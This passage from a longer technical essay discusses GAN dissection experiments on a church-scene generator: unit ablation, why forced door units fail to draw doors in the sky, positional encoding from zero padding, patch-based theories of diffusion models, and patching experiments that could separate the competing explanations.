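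This evidence is indirect because the test records when unit 314 is active but doesn't switch it off. It also comes from kitchens, whereas the windows that were hardest to remove were in bedrooms. The surviving trees are better evidence of redundancy because they remained when the 20 best-matching units were set to zero. They also count against choice as a complete explanation, since a church picture doesn't need a tree, yet the ablation removed only about half of the tree pixels.

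"Redundancy" can mean two things. Several units might each be able to produce the same window, so that one makes up for the loss of another. Or different units might produce different windows or parts of windows, such as tall windows, wide ones, or the lower halves of both. In either case, some windows remain after any one unit is ablated, so an experimenter would have to check whether the remaining windows are of a particular kind to tell the two cases apart.

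Results from the classifier in the 2020 paper suggest that 20 units can matter more in other networks. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important of the 512 units in the classifier's last convolutional layer and tested whether it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead left accuracy at 77.7%, so the 20 units were nearly sufficient for the task. These figures are not directly comparable with the loss of tree pixels, because a tree can shrink gradually, while a yes-or-no answer can fail completely once the evidence becomes weak. Still, they show that representing a category need not take most of a layer's 512 units.

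A fixed list of units can omit some of those responsible for an image flaw. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) describes several units in a layer contributing to the same flaw. In one example, two automatic rankings each supplied 20 units to ablate, but neither set removed a texture error because neither included all the units responsible. Ablating 15 hand-picked units did remove it, so the choice of units evidently mattered more than the number.

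Ablating a longer list of units is not an easy remedy. The same paper reports that FID rises exponentially as more units are ablated, so the pictures quickly become less realistic. Some of the units that help to draw a chair probably also help to draw other things. If so, removing enough units to erase every chair might damage the rest of the picture, and it would be hard to tell whether the chairs vanished because their units were gone or because the whole picture had degraded.

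Choice and redundancy could also both be involved. If nearly every training photograph contains chairs, the discriminator can easily reject a conference room without them, so training might lead the generator to encode chairs in many units. The generator's lack of choice about including chairs would then cause the redundancy that makes an ablation fail. Bau and colleagues come close to this explanation in their 2019 account, which notes that not every object has "a simple causal encoding" and gives tables and chairs as the exceptions. Testing it would require knowing how many units must be ablated to remove each object and how often that object occurs in the training photographs.

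### Attempts with other objects and pictures

The door and tree results all concern pictures that the generator made itself. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) extends this kind of editing to real photographs. It is hard to reproduce a given photograph exactly with a GAN, and the pixels generated for an edit often do not fit the rest of the picture. The paper's method addresses both problems by adapting the generator to the statistics of the individual photograph. A user can then add objects consistent with the background, remove unwanted ones, or change how an object looks.

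These results support the idea that a generator can fit new objects into an existing scene, but they are not a direct replication of the door test. The adaptation step is meant to make the new material match the photograph, so it explains part of the match. In the church experiments, the door appeared in the right style without any change to the weights.

Gurnani and Wu had much less success with insertion in a small student project, *An Analysis of "GAN Dissection"*. They tried to add windows to churches and conference rooms, and chairs to dining rooms and restaurants. For each combination, they selected the object in 50 random images, noted which units were most active there, and kept the ten that came up most often. They then tried inserting the object into ten images and judged the results by eye.

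| Object and scene | Result in ten images |
|---|---|
| Window, church | Something like a window in two |
| Window, conference room | A bright patch or white canvas in six |
| Chair, dining room | Parts of chairs, such as legs and backs, in three |
| Chair, restaurant | No chairs, but a visible change in two |

In several of the church images, the insertion slightly enlarged a nearby window. Bau and colleagues saw the same effect with the small door. In the two restaurant images that changed, carpet and tile floors turned into wood. Gurnani and Wu say this is because most restaurant chairs are wooden. If they are right, their "chair" units had more to do with the material than with the furniture.

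The floors point to a weakness in how they chose the units. A unit that is strongly active at chairs may be just as active elsewhere, and their method did not check for this. The overlap score that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 does, by penalising activity away from the object. They also used ten units where Bau and colleagues used 20, and noted that many of their starting pictures were blurry. With so few trials, the project is minor evidence at best. Its failures probably have more to do with poorly chosen units than with where chairs and windows belong, because chairs failed to appear even in dining rooms and restaurants, where they would be expected.

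## How later layers amplify or cancel an inserted signal

In a supplement to their 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at single locations in layer 4 of the church generator and measured how much the activations in each later layer changed. The change grew to a peak at layer 12, and it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky.

### Tracing the change through the layers

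Units differ in how strongly they usually activate, so raw changes in different units are hard to compare. Bau and colleagues therefore divided the change in each unit by that unit's mean absolute activation and averaged the results over the layer. For a layer ℓ with $N_\ell$ units, one way to write this is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{u} \frac{\mathrm{mean}_p\,|r'_{u,p} - r_{u,p}|}{\mathrm{mean}_{z,p}\,|r_{u,p}|}$$

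where r is the activation without the insertion and r′ the activation with it. A value of 0.1 means that activations changed by about a tenth of their usual size.

A heatmap shows how strongly an insertion at each place affects layer 14, the last layer before the network computes colours. A line plot shows the average change at each layer, with one curve for insertions that visibly changed the picture and another for those that did not.

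Part of the growth probably comes from the averaging. An insertion changes only 20 of layer 4's 32,768 activations, so the average change over that layer starts very low. From layer 5 onwards the change can reach every unit, and each convolution spreads it to more locations. It starts at one location in 64 and can reach 6% of the grid in layer 5 and 35% in layer 12. The average could therefore rise even if no single activation changed much. Spreading doesn't explain the fall after layer 12, because the affected region keeps widening slightly. It also doesn't explain the difference between walls and sky, because the region is the same size in both except near the border.

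Some of the gap between the two curves arises because Bau and colleagues sorted the insertions by outcome. Layer 15 computes each pixel's colour directly from layer 14, so any insertion that visibly changes the picture must also change layer 14. The heatmap is better evidence because it shows effects by location rather than outcome. If the two curves first separated at layer 5, that would mean context matters immediately, while a split at layer 10 would point to something that happens after the generator has laid out its objects.

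### The claim of a veto

Bau and colleagues conclude that a choice in layer 4 to add a door "can be vetoed later" if the door does not suit its context. Their 2019 account attributes this to later layers, and their web page describes places where the GAN "will refuse to draw a door". Their 2020 paper describes a learned "computational structure" that prevents doors in the sky.

These descriptions suggest that something in the network counteracts the door signal. But the 2018 paper also lists two questions its method could not answer: why a door can't be inserted in the sky, and how the GAN suppresses the signal in later layers.

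The trace measures the size of a change, so it can't distinguish between two explanations of the result. Activations associated with sky might cancel the door signal, which is *active suppression*. Or later layers might fail to amplify the signal because amplification depends on activations associated with walls, which are absent in the sky. This is *missing support*.

### Why context needs a nonlinear step

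A convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If forcing the door units changes the input from r to r + Δ, the output of a convolution with weights W changes by

$$W(r + \Delta) - Wr = W\Delta$$

The result does not contain r. If the later layers were only convolutions and upsampling steps, the same change to the door units would have the same effect on a wall and in the sky. The other units would still contribute to the picture, but they could not alter the door units' contribution.

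Context can matter because the generator applies two nonlinear operations after its convolutions. Leaky ReLU passes positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and pixelwise normalisation rescales all the activations at a location together. A full explanation has to identify which operation lets context change the door's effect and where the information about context comes from, which could be the other units at the location or the neighbouring locations.

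### Thresholds that need several inputs

An ordinary ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it works as a threshold. In the following invented example, a later unit helps to draw a door. It receives a door signal d = 1.5, a wall signal b and a sky signal s, where b and s are each 0 or 1. Its output could follow either of two rules:

- missing support: ReLU(d + 0.8b − 1.8)
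- active suppression: ReLU(d − 1.2s − 1.0)

| Signals present besides the door signal | Missing support | Active suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Wall only (b = 1, s = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky only (b = 0, s = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Neither (b = 0, s = 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both (b = 1, s = 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The door experiment covers only the top two rows, where both rules predict the same result. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter would have to create a combination of signals that seldom occurs naturally. If the experimenter removes both the wall and sky signals, missing support predicts no door, while active suppression predicts a door. Adding a wall signal without removing the sky signal reverses these predictions.

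The real network uses leaky ReLUs, which Karras and colleagues set to multiply negative inputs by 0.2, so a signal below the threshold shrinks without disappearing. With leaky ReLUs, both rules predict that switching the door signal from 0 to 1.5 raises the output by 0.7 on a wall and by 0.3 in the sky. The trace also shows a smaller effect for insertions near the sky, but because both rules predict this, the trace isn't evidence for one rule over the other.

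An inserted signal can weaken over several layers, so no single layer has to block the door completely. Layers 5 to 14 all contain leaky ReLUs. A change that passes through three of these in a row, always on the negative side, shrinks to 0.8% of its size before the weights are taken into account.

One reason to expect missing support is that a single requirement for wall-like activations would explain why doors fail to appear in sky, trees and grass, whereas active suppression would need inhibiting signals from each. The generator may also have had little opportunity to learn suppression during training if door units seldom activate in the sky during ordinary generation. But earlier layers may produce stray door activations there, and later layers could have learned to remove them. Recording the door units over the sky in unmodified images would show how often such activations occur.

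The generator could also combine both mechanisms. Some later units might need a wall signal, while a sky signal might inhibit others, and a single unit could have both kinds of weight.

### The other units at the location

The 492 unforced units at the location are the most direct source of context. Each layer-5 activation is computed from a 3 by 3 block of the upsampled layer-4 output, which covers four layer-4 locations. These locations hold 2,048 activations, of which an insertion sets 20.

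Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe a convolutional layer as a memory in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. The activations at one location together form a key, and the layer responds to that key with a pattern of activations in a small patch of the next layer. They found that a given key matches similar parts of a scene across many images. By this account, a sky location with its door units forced on has an unusual key, in which 492 of the 512 entries keep their sky values.

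The supplement to the 2018 paper reports that setting all the units at a location to k tends to produce the object strongly. This suggests that the other units help determine the outcome, but it doesn't show how, because overwriting them removes any sky signal and adds door-related values at the same time. An experimenter could separate the two effects by forcing on the door units and changing only one other group. Setting the units that match sky to zero would test whether they suppress the door, while forcing on units that match brick or building would test whether the door needs their support.

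### Neighbouring locations

Convolutions also mix in signals from neighbouring locations. To measure this effect, Bau and colleagues, in the rewriting paper, took patches of a feature map and ran them through the rest of the network without their surroundings. The isolated patches usually produced the same objects as they did in the full picture. Bau and colleagues then used FID to compare the isolated patches with crops of complete images. They judged that, from layer 4 upwards in Progressive GANs, each location depends little enough on its neighbours to be treated largely on its own.

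This finding counts against the idea that an object needs support from its surroundings, since isolated patches have none. But a patch from a normal image contains all the activations that usually accompany the object, whereas inserting a door supplies only 20 values at one location. The finding also concerns objects in general, and a door could depend on its surroundings more than a tree does.

The search for door units suggests the opposite, since its screening step indicated that the neighbours or the position on the grid mattered at some locations. Both results could hold if objects don't need a wall around them but surrounding sky suppresses them. That would match active suppression in the invented example, where a door appears when neither signal is present but not when sky is. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because k is an average over many doors and may work less well than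 the activations of any particular door.

### Pixelwise normalisation

After each 3 by 3 convolution, the generator rescales the activations at every location. Karras and colleagues give the formula

$$b_{u,p} = \frac{a_{u,p}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} a_{j,p}^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $a_{u,p}$ is the activation of unit u at location p before rescaling, $b_{u,p}$ is the activation afterwards, N is the number of units, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator is the typical size of the activations at that location. Karras and colleagues introduced this step to stop activations from growing out of control as the generator and discriminator compete.

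Each unit's rescaled value depends on all the others, so strong activity elsewhere in the layer can dilute a door signal. As an invented example, suppose 20 door units have the value 3 before rescaling, and the other 492 units have a typical size of 1 on a wall and 2 in the sky. After rescaling, the door units have the value 2.6 on the wall and 1.5 in the sky. The lower value might fall below a threshold in the next layer. But dilution alone can't remove the signal or change its sign, because the formula divides every unit by the same positive number.

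StyleGAN, a later family of GANs, normalises each unit's map by rescaling it separately, using statistics over all locations. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) traces droplet-shaped blobs in the images to this step. It proposes that a strong spike in one place dominates the statistics, which lets the generator control the scale of the signal elsewhere. The blobs disappeared when normalisation was removed from the generator. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) reports that normalisation usually makes activations in the blob even larger than those in the face.

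The church GAN's normalisation instead combines units at the same location, not across locations, so it can't by itself carry information from a wall to a patch of sky. It also may not be essential to realistic scenes. Karras and colleagues found that it made little difference with most datasets, and in their bedroom comparison it changed the average distance from the training images only from 4.02 to 4.01. But Bau and colleagues found that it increased by 19% the number of layer-4 units that match an object or other class. Repeating the door test on a church generator trained without normalisation would show whether normalisation helps keep doors out of the sky.

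### Stronger and wider insertions

The simplest further test would be to raise k. In the invented example with ordinary ReLUs, the later unit switches on in the sky once d exceeds 1.8 under missing support or 2.2 under active suppression. A stronger insertion could therefore reveal where a threshold lies, but the appearance of a door alone would not show which rule applies.

Normalisation makes such a result still harder to interpret. In the wall case above, raising the door units from 3 to 30 increases their rescaled value only from 2.6 to 5.0 and reduces the typical size of the other units from 0.87 to 0.17. A much stronger insertion in the sky would weaken the sky signal in the same way. If a door then appeared, the cause might be the stronger door signal or the weaker sky signal. Very large values also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

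Changing activations over a wider area would test how neighbouring locations affect the result. Forcing door units on across a block of locations would show whether a door needs door activity over a larger area. Copying wall activations into the ring around a sky location would show whether a door needs a wall beside it. If neither change produced a door alone but the two together did, a door would need both kinds of support.

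Later work has made wider edits in GANs, though not to test doors in the sky. Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging*, blended all the units of one generated image into a chosen region of another. For a base image with features $F_0$ and a reference with features $F_1$, the blend at one layer is

$$\tilde F = (1 - M)\odot F_0 + M \odot F_1$$

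where M sets the strength of the blend at each location, from 0 to 1. This let them change a dog's posture or give a portrait another person's mouth. The regions needed only rough alignment. These edits mostly replace a part with a matching part, so their success says little about objects in the wrong place.

Besserve and colleagues combined activations from images of koalas and teddy bears in BigGAN, a generator trained on a thousand classes of object, and one result was a teddy bear in a tree. They copied groups of channels across the whole image, which supplied far more information than switching on a few units at one location would. The result shows that BigGAN, at least, can place an object in a setting borrowed from another class.

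An inserted signal that fits its surroundings poorly can still change the picture. *PandA* (2022), which describes a method for editing parts of generated images, reports that adding appearance vectors at arbitrary locations sometimes gives unrealistic results. Edits to feature maps also tend to introduce more visible flaws than edits to the random numbers at the start. Later layers evidently don't remove every unsuitable signal, so the lack of any visible effect when door units are switched on in the sky may be specific to those units, that layer or that generator.

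### Edits at later layers

Inserting a door at successively later layers could locate where the signal is lost. If a door pattern fails in the sky when inserted at layer 7 but works at layer 8, the computation in layer 8 is probably important. The earliest layer that works is the informative one, since success at layer 14 would be trivial. Copying all of that layer's activations for a door is almost the same as pasting in the finished pixels.

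The experimenter could not reuse the same 20 units in a later layer, because each layer has its own units. Units from layer 10 onwards mostly match materials, edges and colours, so the insertion would have to copy the activations of a whole door region from another image. It would also have to cover more locations, because each location affects a smaller part of the image. In the church generator, one location in layer 4 can affect a region up to 156 pixels across, compared with 36 pixels for layer 8 and 6 for layer 12.

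*Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) calculates similar regions for StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. The widths are 251 pixels from an 8 by 8 grid, 59 from a 32 by 32 grid and 11 from a 128 by 128 grid. They are larger partly because the calculation includes an extra convolution at the starting grid size. The paper links the widest regions to head pose, the middle ones to facial expression, and the narrowest to tone and texture.

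Blending experiments show the same division. When Suzuki and colleagues blended only the layer closest to the input, a dog's body shape changed but the texture of its fur did not. Blending only later layers changed the fur's texture but not the body shape. If the two images differed greatly in structure, late edits tended to leave visible flaws. A door copied into the sky at a late layer might therefore appear as a distorted patch, and a segmentation network might not recognise it.

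Changing more than one layer can also make an edit work better. In BEGAN, a generator of faces, Besserve and colleagues had to intervene on layers 5 and 6 together to get noticeable effects, which they suggest is probably due to the number of layers in BEGAN. Editing two successive layers was also more effective in BigGAN. After a single edit, the next layer may recompute its activations partly from channels that still encode the original image, whereas a second edit would overwrite the result. The same could happen when door units are switched on in the sky. Forcing suitable door units on in layers 4 and 5 together would test this.

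In the rewriting paper, changing the weights of one layer in a StyleGAN2 church generator made trees grow from towers. The later layers still drew the trees with their weights unchanged, which is another reason to doubt that later layers always cancel objects in unusual places.

### Patching single paths

The most direct test would use path patching to follow the signal along individual connections. Path patching builds on activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting activations in one run of a network with activations saved from another. For example, wall activations could be copied into a sky location. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections between components, so the copied values affect one later unit while every other unit still receives the original values (*Mechanistic Interpretability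 for AI Safety*, 2024).

For the door, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Force the door units on at a wall location and at a sky location, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Find a layer-5 unit that responds strongly to the insertion on the wall but weakly in the sky.
3. Recompute that unit in the sky run without the input it receives from sky-related units, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.
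4. Restore that input, then add the input the unit receives from wall-related units in the other run.
5. Continue the altered run to the final image and check for a door.

If the response returns at step 3, the unit was being actively suppressed. If it returns only at step 4, the unit lacked support. Step 5 is needed because a door may depend on many layer-5 units, so restoring one may not visibly change the picture.

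*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one component at a time can't, in general, detect whether two components interact. Its main example is path patching in GPT-2 small, a language model. In the church generator, missing support is an interaction between door and wall signals, so adding either one alone to the sky might do nothing, and patching them one at a time could miss the effect. Detecting it would require comparing four images, with neither signal added, only the door signal, only the wall signal, and both.

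Bau and colleagues have published the church generator's weights, so researchers could look for likely paths before patching any. A strong negative weight from a sky-related unit to a layer-5 unit that the door units excite would suggest that the sky unit suppresses doors, and a strong positive weight from a wall-related unit would suggest support. The weights alone would not be conclusive, because the layer-5 unit may inhibit doors in layer 6, and a negative input to it would then help the door appear.

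## What the generator has learned about where objects belong

A generator's *spatial prior* is what it has learned from its training images about where objects appear and what they appear beside. The church generator could learn its prior without labels because the discriminator could easily have identified a picture as generated if it showed a door hanging in the air.

### How training discourages doors in the sky

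Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{photo}}(x)}{p_{\text{photo}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where the two densities measure how common image x is among photographs and among generated pictures. As an invented example, suppose one photograph in a million shows a door in the sky, but one generated picture in a hundred does. A discriminator that checked only for such doors would give a picture containing one a 0.0001 probability of being real. Its gradient would then push the generator to make fewer of them, and almost no photographs would push the other way.

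Training does less to discourage doors in the sky as they become rare. Long before the generator matched the photographs' rate of one in a million, most training batches would contain none, so the discriminator would seldom have one to reject.

This explains why ordinary generated pictures lack doors in the sky, but not why forcing the door units on there fails. No units were forced on during training, so a generator that never activated its door units over the sky would have passed the discriminator, even if its later layers would have drawn a door anywhere. Training therefore did not directly require the later layers to suppress a door in the sky. The suppression may be a by-product of training, in which door and wall signals nearly always occurred together, so the later layers may have come to depend on both.

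### Neighbours, height and size

The door result mixes three kinds of knowledge:

- **Co-occurrence:** doors appear in walls, near windows and steps, and not surrounded by sky.
- **Position:** doors usually appear in the lower part of the frame.
- **Size:** a door takes up a certain share of its building.

The bar charts from Bau and colleagues group insertions by the object at the location, not by height in the frame, so they mostly concern which objects appear together. The generator was also limited in what it could learn about position from the training pictures. Karras and colleagues added mirror images, which cancel any preference for left or right but not one for high or low.

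The same forced values produced a heavy door on a large stone building and a small one on a hut. The generator could have based the door's size on the wall itself or on how high the wall sits in the frame, because distant buildings tend to stand nearer the horizon and look smaller. Inserting doors at the same height in the frame on near and distant buildings would show which it used.

Some newer systems are trained specifically to place objects. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Affordance-Aware Object Insertion via Mask-Aware Dual Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model to put a given object in a suitable place in a given scene, for example a boat on water and not on the ground. They cut objects out of photographs and trained the model to put them back, using over 3 million examples from 3,439 categories. A blank hole would have revealed the object's position and size, so they filled each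 gap with plausible background. The model therefore has to infer a suitable place from the rest of the scene. The church generator was never trained on placement as a separate task, so what it learned about neighbours, height and size is harder to disentangle.

### Separating sky from height

Sky is nearly always at the top of a church picture, so a low score for sky could reflect either the sky or the height. The failures on grass and trees don't settle which of the two matters in the sky. The two explanations differ only in unusual places:

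| Location | How common | If sky prevents the door | If height prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, low in the frame | Common | Door | Door |
| Sky, high in the frame | Common | No door | No door |
| Wall, high in the frame | Less common | Door | No door |
| Sky, low in the frame | Less common | No door | Door |

The 2020 experiment by Bau and colleagues should include all four cases, because it made insertions across the whole grid, 80,000 in each row. Sorting the results by row as well as by object would distinguish between the two explanations without any new insertions.

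An insertion in low sky can add door pixels to a wall next to it, so the count should leave out locations that touch a building. A door may fail to appear at the top of a tower because it would be far above the ground, whatever its height in the frame. Comparing tower tops that reach different rows would help to distinguish the effects of these two heights.

A more direct test would shift the whole layer-4 feature map up or down by a few rows before forcing the door units on. The places where doors fail to appear should move with the sky if sky is the obstacle, but stay in the same rows if height is. This test has a weakness, because the activations may encode the row they came from, in which case the shifted sky would still carry a signal for "top of the picture".

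### How a convolutional generator encodes position

A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so shifting its input shifts its output, a property called translation equivariance. A fully equivariant network would process the top and bottom of a picture in the same way. The church generator's first layer is not equivariant, because it uses separate weights to compute each cell of the 4 by 4 grid from the random numbers.

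Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, identified a less obvious source of position. A 3 by 3 convolution at the border of the grid needs values from cells that do not exist, and networks commonly fill these in with zeros, which is called zero padding. The weights that fall on the padding then contribute nothing. If the inputs have mean m everywhere, the mean output at location p is

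$$\mathbb{E}[y_p] = b + m\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is inside the grid}]$$

where $w_k$ are the weights, b is a constant, and the last factor is 1 for real cells and 0 for padding.

Suppose every input and weight is 1 and b is 0. The output is then 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. A second such layer gives 81 deep in the interior, 72 one cell in from an edge and 45 on the edge. Each layer extends the border's influence one cell further inward. In the church generator's small early grids, this influence can reach all 64 locations by layer 4.

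Xu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with SinGAN, a GAN that learns from a single image. With padding, it reproduced the layout of a balloon scene, with sky and ground in place, but without padding it produced balloon textures and lost the layout. In StyleGAN2, they replaced the generator's learned starting grid with one repeated value. The pictures still had structured borders when padding was present, but without it a single colour or pattern covered the whole picture.

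They also removed padding from a Progressive GAN, the same design as the church generator, and from DCGAN, an earlier convolutional GAN. They then gave the padding-free versions an explicit position code made of sine and cosine waves. The table shows the sliced Wasserstein distance multiplied by 1,000. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images at several scales, and lower is better.

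| Generator and images | With padding | Without padding | Without padding, with explicit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 4.149 | 8.534 | 5.694 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 19.07 | 31.24 | 17.93 |

The explicit code undid about two thirds of the damage to the face generator and all of the damage to the bedroom generator, which suggests that padding mainly supplied information about position. Some of the damage may have had other causes, since the face generator's score worsened most at the finest scale, where layout should matter least. The face photographs were also cropped so that features line up, which makes position unusually useful. The experiment did not include church photographs, which vary more.

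Xu and colleagues found that padding gives a generator clear information about position at the corners and borders, but only vague information near the centre. Sky usually touches the top border, so the church generator may have clearer positional information there than in the middle of a wall. This makes it harder to rule out height as part of the explanation for the missing doors.

### Location in diffusion models

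Diffusion models also encode position. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model with no explicit positional encoding for locations in its feature maps. They trained linear probes, which are predictors that use a weighted sum of activations, to recover a location's row and column from the activations there. On held-out data, the probes for four blocks of the network were 95.57% to 99.44% accurate. Random guessing would get the row right about 6% of the time on a 16 by 16 grid.

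Surkov and colleagues describe this as a brief sanity check, but a similar result exists for other models. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy for linear probes in the lower blocks of Stable Diffusion models. Accuracy was lower in other blocks, partly because their finer grids have more locations to tell apart. Picture content alone is unlikely to explain such high scores, since sky might suggest "near the top" but would not identify an exact row and column. Zero padding is a likely source of the position information.

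A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Surkov and colleagues found a feature in SDXL Turbo that is active on the right-hand part of images, but turning it up or down did not have the expected effect. To show that height affects where the church generator puts doors, an experimenter would have to change the generator's positional signal and see whether doors appear in different places.

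### A model of scenes or a mosaic of patches

When Bau and colleagues switched off the units that draw trees, the generator showed the walls behind them. They infer that it has a structured model of scenes. If so, it represents a building as an object with parts, some of them hidden, and a door has to be part of a building.

The alternative is that the generator reproduces local statistics, meaning which small patches look right next to each other. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) develops this idea into a theory that predicts individual pictures. It starts from the puzzle that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could only copy its training images. At each denoising step, the model estimates how to change every pixel. The ideal estimate for a finite training set moves the noisy picture toward a weighted average of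 the training images, with the closest images weighted most heavily. As the picture approaches one image, that image's weight grows until the model reproduces it exactly.

Convolutional networks avoid this for two reasons. Each pixel's estimate depends only on a patch of the picture around it (*locality*), and shared weights let that patch match training patches from any position (*equivariance*). Under both constraints, the best estimate for pixel p of noisy picture y is

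$$s_p(y) = \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha}\sum_{q} W_q\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,q_0 - y_p\right), \qquad W_q \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_{\Omega(p)} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,q\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right)$$

Here q runs over all patches in the training images, $q_0$ is the patch's central pixel, $y_{\Omega(p)}$ is the patch of the noisy picture around p, and $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The weights $W_q$ add up to 1. In the finished picture, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

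The result is a mosaic. If the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels, the formula produces an enormous number of black-and-white patterns. The only rule is that each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli gave their formulas and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures. The median r², the share of variation in the network's output that the theory accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96 across four sets of small images. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture becomes a leg without information about how many legs there already are.

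Kamb and Ganguli also found that networks can tie patches to particular positions. For one type of network trained on faces, the version of the theory that predicted best let a patch match only training patches from the same place. They suggest this is because eyes and mouths occur in similar places across the face photographs. Sky also tends to appear at the top of church photographs, so a church generator might learn to use height too. In the version with zero padding, by contrast, patches away from the border carry no information about their height. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes this version as separating only centre patches, two kinds of edge patches and corner patches.

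Researchers dispute where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues present evidence that it comes from the statistics of the training images. If so, networks without convolutions could learn similar local rules from the same photographs. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that generate discrete values and points out that locality greatly reduces the number of possible patterns. With two possible values per pixel, a 32 by 32 image has 2¹⁰²⁴ patterns, but a 5 by 5 patch has about 34 million.

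Most modern diffusion models also use self-attention, which lets every location draw on every other. Kamb and Ganguli's theory was less accurate for a network with self-attention, with a median r² of 0.77 on 100 images, though this was still above the 0.48 for a formula for pure copying. In many cases, the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*. They argue that self-attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and they confirmed this on a specially constructed dataset.

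Long-range attention may matter less than this suggests. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still made coherent pictures when every self-attention layer was limited to a window 13 locations wide. But on the network's coarsest grids, that window covers most of the picture, so the test does not show that small patches are enough for coherence.

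### What each account predicts for the door

Both accounts predict no door in open sky. On the scene account, there is no building for the door to belong to. On the local account, a faint door signal surrounded by sky resembles a training patch of sky more than any patch containing a door, so the pixels become sky. Other insertions would separate them better:

| Where the door units are forced on | Structured scene model | Local statistics |
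|---|---|---|
| A piece of wall copied into the sky | Probably no door, because no building is there | A door |
| A wide block of sky | No door | Possibly a door, with a strip of wall around it |
| A front wall that already has its main door | Fewer doors, if the generator has learned how many are usual | A second door, if the first is far enough away |

If the generator relies on local statistics, the wide block could succeed because the inside of a large enough door looks normal patch by patch. Only the door's edge would be unusual, and the generator could make the edge resemble the training images by adding some wall.

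Applying the patch theory to the church generator is only an analogy, because a GAN does not repeatedly pull patches toward training examples. The rewriting paper by Bau, Liu and colleagues does offer some support for the local account in GANs. It found that isolated pieces of a feature map usually produced the same objects as they did in the full picture. But the two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because the region that a single layer-4 location can affect is large enough to hold a small church. Statistics over regions that size could include much of what people would call knowledge of a scene.

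### Asking for an unusual place with a prompt

The church generator takes only random numbers as input, so it can't be prompted for a door in the sky. A text-to-image model can, and a prompt changes far more than forcing on a unit does. In SDXL Turbo, the prompt feeds into every location through 11 transformer blocks, so it can change an object and its surroundings together. In the church generator, by contrast, forcing on the door units leaves the activations that produce the sky unchanged.

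Prompts can produce combinations that are presumably rare in photographs. Surkov and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo for a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Switching off individual features removed the sloth's face or changed the suit, so the picture evidently contained both. But prompts are not fully reliable even for more ordinary requests. When preparing tests of adding an object, Surkov and colleagues kept only the 27 of 50 examples in which the generated images showed everything relevant and a segmentation network had outlined it correctly. Some of the other 23 may have shown everything relevant but been outlined incorrectly.

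A pattern in the training pictures can become a firm limit in one network but not in another. In a small experiment, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested whether diffusion models trained on pictures with one object each could place objects at several marked locations. A standard model drew one object however many locations were marked. A version that processed the picture in patches, using only the markers inside each patch, could place up to five. This version also received each patch's absolute position, so position information did not prevent the extra objects. The standard model processed whole pictures and could learn that each contained exactly one object. The patches covered too little of the picture for the other version to learn this.

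The church generator's prior also seems to be a strong default rather than a fixed limit, since larger edits in other GANs made trees grow from towers and put a teddy bear in a tree. Forcing on 20 units at one location may be too small a change to override it.

A fair comparison of prompts and forced units would use the same text-to-image model for both. An experimenter could prompt for a door in the sky, force on a door feature while prompting for a plain sky, and then do both together, using the same random numbers each time. Testing each method on ordinary requests, such as a door in a wall, would show how often it fails even in a suitable place. If the prompt produced the door in the sky and the feature alone did not, that would show that the model can draw a door there and that the feature fails for lack of a suitable context.

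## What forcing units on can and cannot prove

When forcing door units on adds nothing to a patch of sky, this shows that the generator does not allow doors there only if three assumptions hold. The segmentation network must be able to recognise a door in the sky. The forced activations must be close enough to normal ones to show how the generator normally behaves. The result for 20 units at one strength in one layer must also hold for every other way of inserting a door.

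### Could the segmentation network miss a door?

The segmentation network learned from photographs of ordinary scenes, where doors are in walls, so it probably relies partly on an object's surroundings to identify it. It might label a door in the sky as a window, or as more sky.

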